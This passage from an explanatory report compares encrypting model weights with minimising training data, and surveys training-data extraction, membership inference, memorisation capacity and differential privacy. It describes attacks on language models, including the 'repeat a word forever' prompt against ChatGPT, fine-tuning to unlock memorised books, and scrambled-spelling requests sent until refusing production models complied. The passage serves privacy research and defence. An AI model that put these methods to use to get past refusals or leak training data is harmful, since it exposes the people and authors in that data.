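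Some of the authors disclose a financial interest in the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. These interests bear most directly on the recommendations about testing, auditing, standards and agents. The link to confidential computing is weaker, although Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a white paper on it with Anthropic. RAND had the work checked by independent reviewers who had the disclosures, and the workshop participants provided the scores, but Irregular's researchers helped design the scoring process.

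An earlier survey came closer to asking about stored weights. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5. "Weight security and key management" averaged 4.50 for importance, so raters tended to agree strongly that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. It averaged only 3.25 for tractability, which measured whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that this area, like several others in applied security, probably needs larger, multi-year programmes.

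That low score is about research funding. A company can already encrypt its checkpoints with existing products, even if nobody has yet found a good way to manage keys across tens of thousands of chips. The sample was also tiny. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part and only four rated this area, so one person changing a score by one point would have moved the average by 0.25. O'Brien and colleagues add that their respondents included many machine-learning academics and may have underrepresented views on privacy, the field minimisation belongs to.

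The expert rankings and the guides are therefore less contradictory than they look. The NSA and its partners wrote mainly to tell organisations that use AI in their daily work what to do now, while Gekker and colleagues asked what the field still has to build, mainly for the most advanced AI. The high scores for confidential computing are good evidence that specialists do not consider encrypting stored weights sufficient for the most valuable models, but weak evidence against doing it.

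### The argument for doing them early

Organisations were encrypting files and deleting old records long before they trained language models, so neither control requires a research breakthrough. The NSA and its partners describe AES-256, encryption with a 256-bit key, as the de facto industry standard, and say experts consider it resistant to quantum computers. Engineers already know how to use it, and most have software that uses it.

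Both controls also take little work compared with redesigning a system. Encrypting a stored checkpoint does not change the model or its answers, and deleting an old export of customer calls can take minutes. Moving a large model to confidential computing takes much more work. Gekker and colleagues list model loading, communication between machines, monitoring and performance among the things engineers have to work out.

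Encryption requires someone to manage the keys, and losing the only key to an encrypted checkpoint is as bad as losing the checkpoint itself. Minimising data costs little before training but can be very expensive afterwards, when it may require retraining the model, which is a good reason to do it early.

Both controls keep working when other defences fail, which is the strongest point in their favour. If an intruder gets past logins, firewalls and monitoring, a deleted record is still gone, and an encrypted file is still unreadable if the key is stored elsewhere. Neither control depends on anyone noticing an attack, and Hugging Face took a weekend to notice the one on its systems.

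A less flattering explanation for encryption's popularity is that it's easy to check. An auditor can see in a minute whether storage encryption is on. It takes much longer to find out whether only the right people can use the key, and an organisation can have encryption switched on while every researcher's account can decrypt every checkpoint. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI security audits could become a box-ticking exercise in which organisations improve their scores more than their defences. By contrast, OWASP notes that ISO/IEC standards, the international standards many auditors work from, do not yet cover minimisation, so auditors have less to check it against.

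Encryption therefore deserves priority only if access to the key is also controlled. Abugharbia and colleagues similarly advise setting up access controls first and then adding encryption. An organisation whose staff share one administrator password should fix that before encrypting anything.

### What each control might be worth

Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the two. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on 100,000 customer records. Its expected loss in a year from theft of the model is

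chance of theft × (value of the model + records recoverable × harm per record)

The "value of the model" here means what the company would lose if someone else had a copy, which may be more or less than it paid for training. As an illustration, suppose the chance of theft is 2% a year, the model is worth $500,000, and a thief could recover 1,000 records (1% of the total) from the weights, each causing $200 of harm. The harm from the records is then 1,000 × $200 = $200,000, and the expected loss is 2% × ($500,000 + $200,000) = $14,000 a year.

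| Measure | Chance of theft | Value of model | Harm from records | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 2% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $14,000 |
| Records cut to 10,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $10,400 |
| Chance of theft halved | 1% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $7,000 |
| Both | 1% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $5,200 |

On these figures, encryption that halves the chance of theft saves $7,000 a year, and cutting the records saves $3,600. Encryption saves more because most of the potential loss comes from the model itself. Together they save $8,800 rather than $10,600, because each control reduces the loss that the other can prevent.

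The result depends heavily on the assumption that encryption halves the chance of theft. If only a fifth of that chance came from thieves who get the file without the key, perfect encryption would lower it from 2% to 1.6% and the expected loss to $11,200. That saves $2,800, less than minimisation saves. In this example, encryption saves more than minimisation only if it removes more than about 26% of the chance of theft.

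The harm per record matters just as much. Cutting the records by 90% removes 0.9 × D, where D is the harm from the recoverable records. Halving the chance has the same effect as removing half of everything at stake, or 0.5 × (V + D), where V is the value of the model. Minimisation is therefore the better choice when

0.9 × D > 0.5 × (V + D), or D > 1.25 × V

For a $500,000 model, that happens when D is above $625,000, or $625 for each of the 1,000 recoverable records. A leaked delivery address might cost less than that, and a leaked psychiatric diagnosis might cost much more.

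The formula also leaves out the more direct loss from theft of the training set itself. A thief who copies it gets all 100,000 records instead of 1% of them, which at $200 each comes to $20 million. If the chance of that is also 2% a year, the expected annual loss is $400,000, and cutting the records to 10,000 reduces it to $40,000. Encrypting the weights would make no difference, although encrypting the dataset might. So for a company that keeps its training set, minimisation could easily be worth far more than encrypting the model. OWASP allows organisations to archive the original data separately, under access controls, for future use, but a thief who reaches the archive still gets all the records.

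The 2% is the least reliable figure, because too few thefts of weights have become public for anyone to estimate the chance well. An average can also be misleading for a small company. An expected loss of $14,000 a year means a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing $700,000, and a company that could not survive that loss should be willing to spend more than the average would justify.

### How the order changes with the organisation

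The next table applies the same formula to four kinds of organisation, again with invented figures. It compares cutting the records by 90% with halving the chance of theft.

| Organisation | Chance a year | Value of model | Harm from records | Expected loss | With 90% fewer records | With chance halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 2% | $1 billion | $10 million | $20.2 million | $20.02 million | $10.1 million |
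| Hospital | 2% | $200,000 | $2 million | $44,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 |
| Device maker | 20% | $5 million | $50,000 | $1.01 million | $1.001 million | $505,000 |
| Open-weight publisher | 100% | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | Not possible |

A frontier developer should protect its weights first. Gekker and colleagues write that these now represent billions of dollars of research and development, and they expect state intelligence services to make them a priority target. Even a small improvement is therefore worth paying for. In this example, lowering the chance of theft by a hundredth, from 2% to 1.98%, would reduce expected losses by about $200,000 a year. This helps explain why specialists in frontier AI look beyond storage encryption to costly hardware. Minimisation comes second but is still worthwhile, since it saves $180,000 a year. The formula counts only the developer's own loss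 and leaves out the harm to other people if a thief used the model to attack them, so the public has a stronger interest in protecting the weights than the company does.

The hospital in the table has fine-tuned a published model on patients' notes. Anyone can download the original, so the hospital would lose commercially only what the fine-tuning added. Abugharbia and colleagues point out that if a similar model is public, attackers can practise on that one whether or not the owner shares its own. The patients have much more to lose, because they can't change a diagnosis as they would a password. The hospital should therefore minimise first, then encrypt both the dataset and the weights. It may find it easier to remove fields from the records than to remove whole patients, since a model that has to recognise a rare disease needs data from the few people who have it. If the hospital rents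 a model from another company instead, it has no weights to encrypt, and the main thing it can control is how much patient information it sends.

**Device maker.** A company that sells cameras with a built-in model gives every buyer physical access to a copy of the weights. If one skilled buyer extracts them, that buyer has the model used in every camera of that type, which is why the table gives a much higher chance of theft. Encryption comes first here, but the key needs to be in hardware that the buyer cannot easily read, not on the same memory chip as the file. How much minimisation matters depends on what the camera has learned to recognise. A model trained on pictures of parcels can reveal little about anyone, while one trained on customers' faces could put the device maker in much the same position as the hospital.

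**Open-weight publisher.** Encrypting the released file is pointless for a publisher of open weights, because nobody has to steal the model. The table therefore shows a 100% chance that attackers will have it and no loss from their having it. The loss from the records is better read as a single loss at release than a yearly one. Minimisation has to come first and be finished before release. Encryption is still useful for unreleased models, early checkpoints and the raw training data. For the released weights, the publisher's remaining security task is to let people check that their copy is genuine. The NSA and its partners recommend digital signatures and cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if the file does) for detecting altered datasets, and both work just as well for a file of weights.

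## What can an attacker learn about the training data?

An attacker can copy the files that hold the training data, or recover parts of the data from the trained model. Copying the files gives the attacker everything in them, usually including names and dates. Recovering data from the model normally gives only fragments, but it can work after the developer has deleted the dataset, and the attacker may need only a customer account.

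### Copying the stored files

In March 2024 researchers at the security company UpGuard found that Veritone, a US government contractor, had left two databases open on servers in Microsoft's government cloud. The servers gave access to roughly 1.6 billion documents, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024). Only some of these were AI training data. The rest included employees' login details, system logs and data from clients such as the Department of Homeland Security. A cloud misconfiguration caused the exposure, and Veritone fixed it within about a week.

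Microsoft's AI researchers made a similar mistake when publishing image-recognition models. Their download link gave users access to the entire storage account, according to TechRound's *Microsoft AI Research Exposes Terabytes of Sensitive Data on GitHub*. The link exposed 38 terabytes of data, which SecurityWeek says included backups of two employees' workstations, private keys, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. Encrypting the disks would probably not have helped in either case, because the settings gave outsiders access.

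Some deliberately public datasets contain secrets. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Anyone can read these credentials in the files, and a model trained on the files may have stored some of them.

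### Four terms for what a model can reveal

Suppose that a caller in one of the example model's transcripts says, "My phone number is 555-6789."

**Memorisation**, as before, means that the sentence is recoverable from the weights, even if nobody has yet found a way to do it.

**Extraction** means getting the model to output a secret from its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict test. The attacker types the words that came before the secret in the training data, and the model's most likely continuation has to match the secret word for word. If the training data contained "My phone number is" followed by a number, the attacker would type those four words and the model would have to continue with that exact number.

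**Membership inference** means working out whether a record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record, or a good part of it. In an example from the ICO, a model trained on hospital records predicts when patients will go home. An attacker who finds that someone's record was in the training set learns that this person visited one of the hospitals. The attack works because models are usually more confident about records they were trained on.

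**Model inversion** means using the model to work out unknown facts about someone in the training set. The ICO describes a model that predicted doses of a blood-thinning drug. Researchers who knew some of the patients' demographic details could use the model to infer their genetic markers. In another case, researchers sent random images to a face-recognition system and used its confidence scores to rebuild the faces it had learned. The results were blurry, but human reviewers matched them to the right people with 95% accuracy.

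NIST (2025) also lists property inference, in which an attacker learns something about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with a particular disease. Most research on these attacks against language models concerns extraction and membership inference.

### Early extraction experiments

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated a large number of passages with GPT-2 and looked for those to which it assigned a much higher probability than a separate measure, such as another language model, did. This comparison helps exclude common phrases, which are likely under any model, and find text such as a stranger's address, which should be likely only under a model trained on it. They picked 1,800 candidates, and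 OpenAI helped confirm that more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

The experiment showed that a model can store individual passages almost perfectly even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than new text. Many people had assumed that this small average difference meant a model like GPT-2 would not leak training data.

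In the 2022 study, Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured what makes this more likely. They took passages from the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, and gave the beginning of each to models trained on that collection. They counted a success if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

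These rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the whole dataset. To check for lucky guesses, they also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. The effect of prompt length is less of a privacy concern than it seems, because an attacker who needs 450 tokens of a document to get the next 50 already has most of it.

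Nasr and colleagues extended extraction to ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. ChatGPT complied at first, then usually drifted into other text, some of it copied from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on this work, reports that the rate at which ChatGPT output training data was 150 times higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, which had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

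### Extracting whole books

More recent experiments have concentrated on books, because researchers can compare the output with a known original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

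p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which means roughly one success in 1,000 tries.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection the books came from, but it had memorised essentially all of *1984*. For the first Harry Potter book, passages the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the text, and those it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91%. Given only the book's first few words, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was below 0.4% on every model.

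A model can sometimes produce the correct text by predicting it well rather than remembering it, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should set their threshold for memorization using similar text the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues had already run such a check with books published after Llama was trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, nothing came near 0.1%.

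Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and repeatedly asked for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers sent many versions of the request with scrambled spelling and word order until one worked. The table gives their best run on the first Harry Potter book.

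| Model | Share of the book recovered | Scrambled requests needed | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The results show that refusals and filters on a live service did not reliably stop the models from outputting memorised text. The results can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the researchers used different settings for each service. Most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book, and all four models are now well behind current ones.

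Popular books are an extreme case because their sentences occur on a great many web pages. The book experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could recover a phone number that one customer mentioned in one call.

### How much can the weights hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings. One random string is no help in predicting another, so a model can do better than chance only by storing the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained

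64 × log₂(2,048) = 64 × 11 = 704 bits

of information. The researchers calculated how many of those bits each trained model had stored, and used more and more strings until the total stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete strings. Across their models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that gives

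8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

This limits how much the weights can store, and an attacker could recover far less than that. Real text has patterns, and a model trained on more text than it can store begins to use its capacity for those patterns, so it retains less about particular passages. What it retains may be spread too thinly to use. Dividing 28.8 billion bits evenly over 15 trillion tokens would leave about an eighth of a bit for each 64-token passage, but identifying one exactly takes roughly 250 bits, even with a good language model. The attacker also has to find a prompt that makes the model output the passage.

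But models do not divide their storage evenly across their training data, and 28.8 billion bits could hold more than 800 million ten-digit phone numbers, so the limit gives little assurance that any one person's data is safe.

The limit also measures information rather than length of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 6-billion-parameter model from the 2022 study could store 2.7 gigabytes, yet it could apparently reproduce at least 1% of the Pile, or about 8 gigabytes. Both figures can be right because the Pile contains many repeated passages and a good language model can compress ordinary English to roughly an eighth of its size.

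The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an estimate for one family of models and one way of training them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits with a different set-up. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these estimates give a capacity of between 0.8 and 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues consider their 3.6-bit figure a lower estimate, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

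### What changes when the attacker has the weights

A thief with the weights avoids a service's query limits and any filter that blocks answers matching known books or phone numbers. The thief can also see the exact probability of every possible next token. Commercial services often hide these probabilities, and Ahmed and colleagues had to work from the text of the answers alone.

A thief who has the weights can calculate the exact probability of a passage in one pass through the model. Without the weights, an attacker would need about 1,000 requests on average to see a passage that has a 0.1% chance of coming out, which would take ten days at a limit of 100 a day. A thief who has the weights and knows a customer's name and all but the last four digits of the phone number can also calculate the probability of each of the 10,000 possible endings, probably within minutes, and see whether one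 stands out, though it might not.

The thief can also fine-tune the model to make it reveal training text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models on novels by Haruki Murakami, after which they reproduced long passages from other authors' books. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but computer-generated stories had little effect. The passages must therefore have been in the weights already, and fine-tuning on similar text made them easier to extract. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so an attacker may not need to steal the model to try this. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) shows pieces of *New York Times* articles that researchers extracted from ChatGPT in this way.

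Stealing several checkpoints may reveal more of the training data than stealing one. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that attacks on smaller models and earlier checkpoints extracted different passages, and that combining attacks could as much as double the amount extracted. A thief can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, which is often free to download. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the difference between the two to approximate the fine-tuning data.

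For some attacks, access to the weights adds little. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, concludes that membership inference is only marginally stronger against models with published weights than against closed ones. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that reconstruct training data, found that full access improved several of them, especially the better ones, but not all. These small gains may partly reflect weak attack methods. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) introduced an attack that trains the model further to reconstruct suspected training text, and it consistently beat methods that only observe the model. Current results may therefore understate what an attacker with enough time could learn from stolen weights.

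### Most single records are hard to detect

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with advantages that few real attackers would have. To judge whether a document was in a model's training set, the attacker trains many similar models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each, and generally used 128 for each attack.

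The measure of success was AUC, the chance that the attack gives a random document from the training set a higher score than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When the models had seen each document once, with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. An attack in that range is better than guessing, but far too unreliable to establish that a particular person's record was in the data.

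Morris and colleagues were even more sceptical, after studying a simpler attack that checks only how well the model predicts a document. They found that the attack gets weaker as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity, and predicted that it would do no better than guessing on an average document once there were 100 or more training tokens per parameter. The example model has 15 trillion training tokens and a trillion parameters, or only 15 tokens per parameter, so it is closer to the conditions that Hayes and colleagues tested.

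Detecting that a document was in the training data is also much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The sceptical results describe average documents, and the books that were extracted whole are exceptions, so the two findings are consistent. Repetition explains much of the difference. It also helps explain why GPT-2 leaked some strings that occurred in only one document. The model had gone through its data about 12 times, and a string could occur many times within one page. So a person whose details appear once in a very large corpus is probably at low risk if the model is trained on that corpus only once. But if a model trained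 on a billion documents leaked only one in a million, it would still leak 1,000 documents.

### Why fine-tuning on a small dataset is riskier

Fine-tuning removes most of the conditions that protect an average record. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 patient notes of 500 tokens each. The notes total 5 million tokens, or about 20 million characters. At roughly one bit per character, they contain about 20 million bits of information. The model can store 28.8 billion bits, more than 1,000 times as much. By contrast, the text for a first training run on 15 trillion tokens contains about 2,000 times more information than the model can store.

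Many organisations fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original model unchanged. An adapter may still have room to memorise the training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), adapters on one model stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about 20 million bits, as much information as all 10,000 notes, though it would not normally use all its capacity to memorise them. When Morris and colleagues trained models from scratch on very small sets of real text, they could extract every passage by supplying its first 32 tokens.

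Developers also tend to train on a small dataset several times. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset once and the same kind of model on half of it twice, so the total amount of training was equal. AUC was 0.62 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. With another model, ten passes over the same data raised AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. They also found that models were more likely to reveal documents seen late in training, which is when fine-tuning data is used.

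Personal details are more likely to leak if they are repeated in the training data. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, examined how leakage after fine-tuning is affected by the frequency of personal details, the language, the task and the size of the model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites their work as confirmation that frequency matters in fine-tuning as well as in the first, larger round of training. This is a problem for hospitals because the patients with the most to lose are often those with long illnesses, whose names and diagnoses recur in dozens of notes. Removing duplicate notes would not fix it, since each note is different.

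A successful membership inference attack can do more harm when the training set covers a specific group of people. Learning that a person was in the training set of a model for HIV patients reveals their diagnosis, whereas learning that someone's writing was among billions of web pages reveals almost nothing.

Developers can test for leaks before release by planting fake records, called canaries, in the training data and trying to recover them. Some kinds of canary reveal leaks that others miss. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* warns that a few records can be badly exposed even when the average result is reassuring. A hospital should therefore try to extract details of the patients who appear most often in its notes, and judge the model by the worst result.

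## How is a training set minimised, and what does it cost?

Developers do most minimisation before training, while they can still keep a record out of the weights. For the customer-service transcripts, they start by deciding what the model is for and finish by deleting whatever is left over from training. Most of the steps have little downside, and some improve the model. The main exception is differential privacy, which gives the strongest guarantee but still considerably reduces a model's ability.

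### Purpose and fields

The company first needs a purpose narrow enough to exclude some data. "Sending each enquiry to the right department" gives no reason to keep card numbers or recordings of callers' voices, whereas "improving customer service" would justify keeping every transcript for ever. The company should also decide at this stage how accurate the model has to be, because once it has seen the results it will probably treat the most accurate version as the necessary one.

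The next step is to choose which fields to keep. The ICO points out that data scientists already have standard methods for this, and that these go some way towards meeting the minimisation rule. A simple method is to train a small model with every field, remove one field, train again, and compare the errors on records that neither model has seen. OWASP suggests checking fairness and robustness as well as correctness before removing a field. Testing fields in groups also helps. Postcode and town may each look unnecessary while the other is still there, so a company that tests them separately might drop both and lose information it needed.

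Transcripts are harder to trim than tables because callers put many facts into one block of text. If the opening question is enough to route a call, the company can keep only that question.

### How many records are enough?

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training set grows. Suppose that for the routing model it is

error = 0.05 + 2/√n

where n is the number of transcripts. The 0.05 is a floor that no amount of data will remove, perhaps because some callers are too vague for anyone to route. The other term shrinks slowly, and halving it takes four times as many records.

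| Transcripts | Error | Reduction from 1,000 more transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 40,000 | 6% | 0.012 percentage points |
| 160,000 | 5.5% | 0.0016 percentage points |

If the company decided beforehand that a 6% error rate was good enough, it needs 40,000 transcripts. Using 160,000 would mean holding another 120,000 people's calls to avoid five mistakes in every 1,000 enquiries. That could be worthwhile for an ambulance service, but it is hard to justify for refunds. The number of transcripts needed rises steeply as the target approaches the floor, and an error rate of 5.1% would take four million.

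The company could instead stop collecting once, for example, 1,000 extra transcripts would lower the error by less than 0.01 percentage points. Since the slope of this curve is −1/n^1.5, collection would end at about 46,000 transcripts.

Nobody knows the curve in advance, so the company has to estimate it by training on samples of increasing size. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, built a stopping rule this way. Their method starts with a small sample, then repeatedly collects another batch and refits the curve until the slope falls below a chosen threshold. They tested it on models that predict how people will rate films and local businesses. In one test, a rule given the whole curve would have stopped after collecting 41% of the available business ratings, and their method stopped at 42%. Fitting a single power law (a curve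 of the form a × n^b) instead delayed stopping until 61%, and adding a fixed floor, as in the example above, reduced this only to 53%.

The simpler curves overestimate later gains because they are fitted mostly to the period of steep improvement, and improvement tends to slow after that. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore fit three power laws, one for when the model has too little data to learn much, one for steady improvement and one for diminishing returns. Their evidence covers only recommendation systems with at most 5,000 users, and the estimates were noisier on smaller datasets. The approach should also work for fine-tuning on transcripts, though the numbers may differ. Repeated training runs are affordable at that scale but would be very expensive for a frontier model.

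Minimising a training set can make a model less fair as well as less accurate if it leaves too few records from small groups, which is a common objection to it. An average error can hide this. Suppose 1% of the 40,000 callers speak Welsh, and the model can learn to route their calls only from other Welsh calls. With 400 transcripts, the formula gives an error of 15% for them. The company can address this without keeping everything, by drawing a separate curve for each group, then keeping more of the Welsh calls and discarding more of the English ones. The legal rule allows for this, since it requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited, and Shanmugam and colleagues note that adequacy can sometimes require collecting more. However, Welsh speakers then carry more of the risk of a leak. In the same experiments, methods that selected the most informative ratings took a large share of them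 from a few users.

### Duplicates

Removing duplicates is one of the few privacy measures that also tends to improve the model. Software can find exact copies by comparing a short code computed from each document, and near copies by comparing the short phrases they contain. It can find repeated passages by searching for long identical runs of tokens.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage about 1,000 times as often, on average, when it occurred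 ten times in the training data as when it occurred once.

In later training recipes, developers often repeat their best documents on purpose, which can bring repetition back after the data has been cleaned. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google training mixture in which a single document could appear up to seven times. For long-term patients, whose many notes all differ, limiting the number of records per person would help more than deduplication, but the model would learn less about long illnesses.

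### Names, numbers and other identifiers

The company can delete a caller's name or pseudonymise it, which means replacing it with a code such as "Customer 4821". A code lets the model link sentences about the same person, but somebody may keep a table that matches codes to names, and OWASP warns that a thief who gets the table can undo the protection. The ICO treats pseudonymised records as personal data for the same reason. If the model doesn't need to connect one call with another, a plain placeholder such as "[NAME]", with no table, is safer. Engineers can also make facts less precise, for example by replacing a date of birth with a decade, or change numbers randomly while preserving their overall pattern.

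Any detection program will miss some identifiers. Callers misspell names and read out phone numbers as "double five, five". If 40,000 transcripts contain three identifiers each and the program finds 98% of them, 2,400 remain. That is far better than leaving all 120,000, and those that occur only once are the hardest for an attacker to extract from the model. The company should have people check a random sample of the cleaned transcripts to estimate how many identifiers remain.

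People can be recognisable even without their names. The time, place and events of a call may identify the caller, especially if only one person in a village rang about a stolen wheelchair. One test for this is k-anonymity, which requires at least k people in the dataset to share each combination of such details. It works reasonably well for a table with five columns but poorly for free text, where almost every call is unique.

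Removing risky records can also expose other people. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) removed the images most vulnerable to membership inference from an image classifier's training set and retrained the classifier. Some images that had been safe then became vulnerable. Whether a record stands out depends on the other records, so if a hospital removes its three rarest cases, the fourth becomes the rarest. The hospital therefore has to repeat its leak tests on the new model, because the old results may no longer apply to the remaining patients.

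### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy avoids that problem by covering every record at once, whatever else is in the dataset. A training procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of models that training might produce. In words, adding or removing one person's record can hardly change the chance of getting any particular kind of model. The number ε (epsilon) limits the change, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. Smaller values give more privacy.

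With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Ignoring δ, an attacker who initially sees a 50% chance that a record was in the training set can become at most 88% sure after studying the weights. One who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%. With ε = 16, e^ε is almost nine million, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, although the noise may still hinder real attacks.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who has stolen the weights and has unlimited time. It doesn't hide information that many records share. If 500 callers read out the same password, the model may learn it, because removing any one of those calls would barely change the model.

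### How private training works

The usual method changes the ordinary training loop as follows.

1. Draw a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of being in it.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, which is the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the error on that example fastest.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C, so that no example can pull the weights further than that.
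4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Add the step to a running total of privacy spent, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Private training needs very large batches. Sinha and colleagues used a σ of about 0.61 for VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. If C is 1, the noise across a billion weights has a combined length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000. Their batches held about 518,000 examples, whose clipped gradients could add up to a length of 518,000 if they all pointed in the same direction. The model can therefore still learn a pattern that many examples share. With a batch of 1,000, the total could never exceed 1,000, which is too small to stand out from the noise.

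The team used a lot of computing for a model small enough to run on a phone. They trained it on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps. At 1,024 tokens per example, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person or document. Repeated sequences count separately, so the guarantee is much weaker for a passage that appeared seven times, whose ε could be as high as 14 under the general rule for groups of records. Someone whose name is on thousands of web pages gets hardly any formal protection.

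Sinha and colleagues tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the earlier Gemma models without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. The test covers only one way of extracting text, but together with the mathematical guarantee, the result is good evidence against memorisation.

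The loss of ability was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
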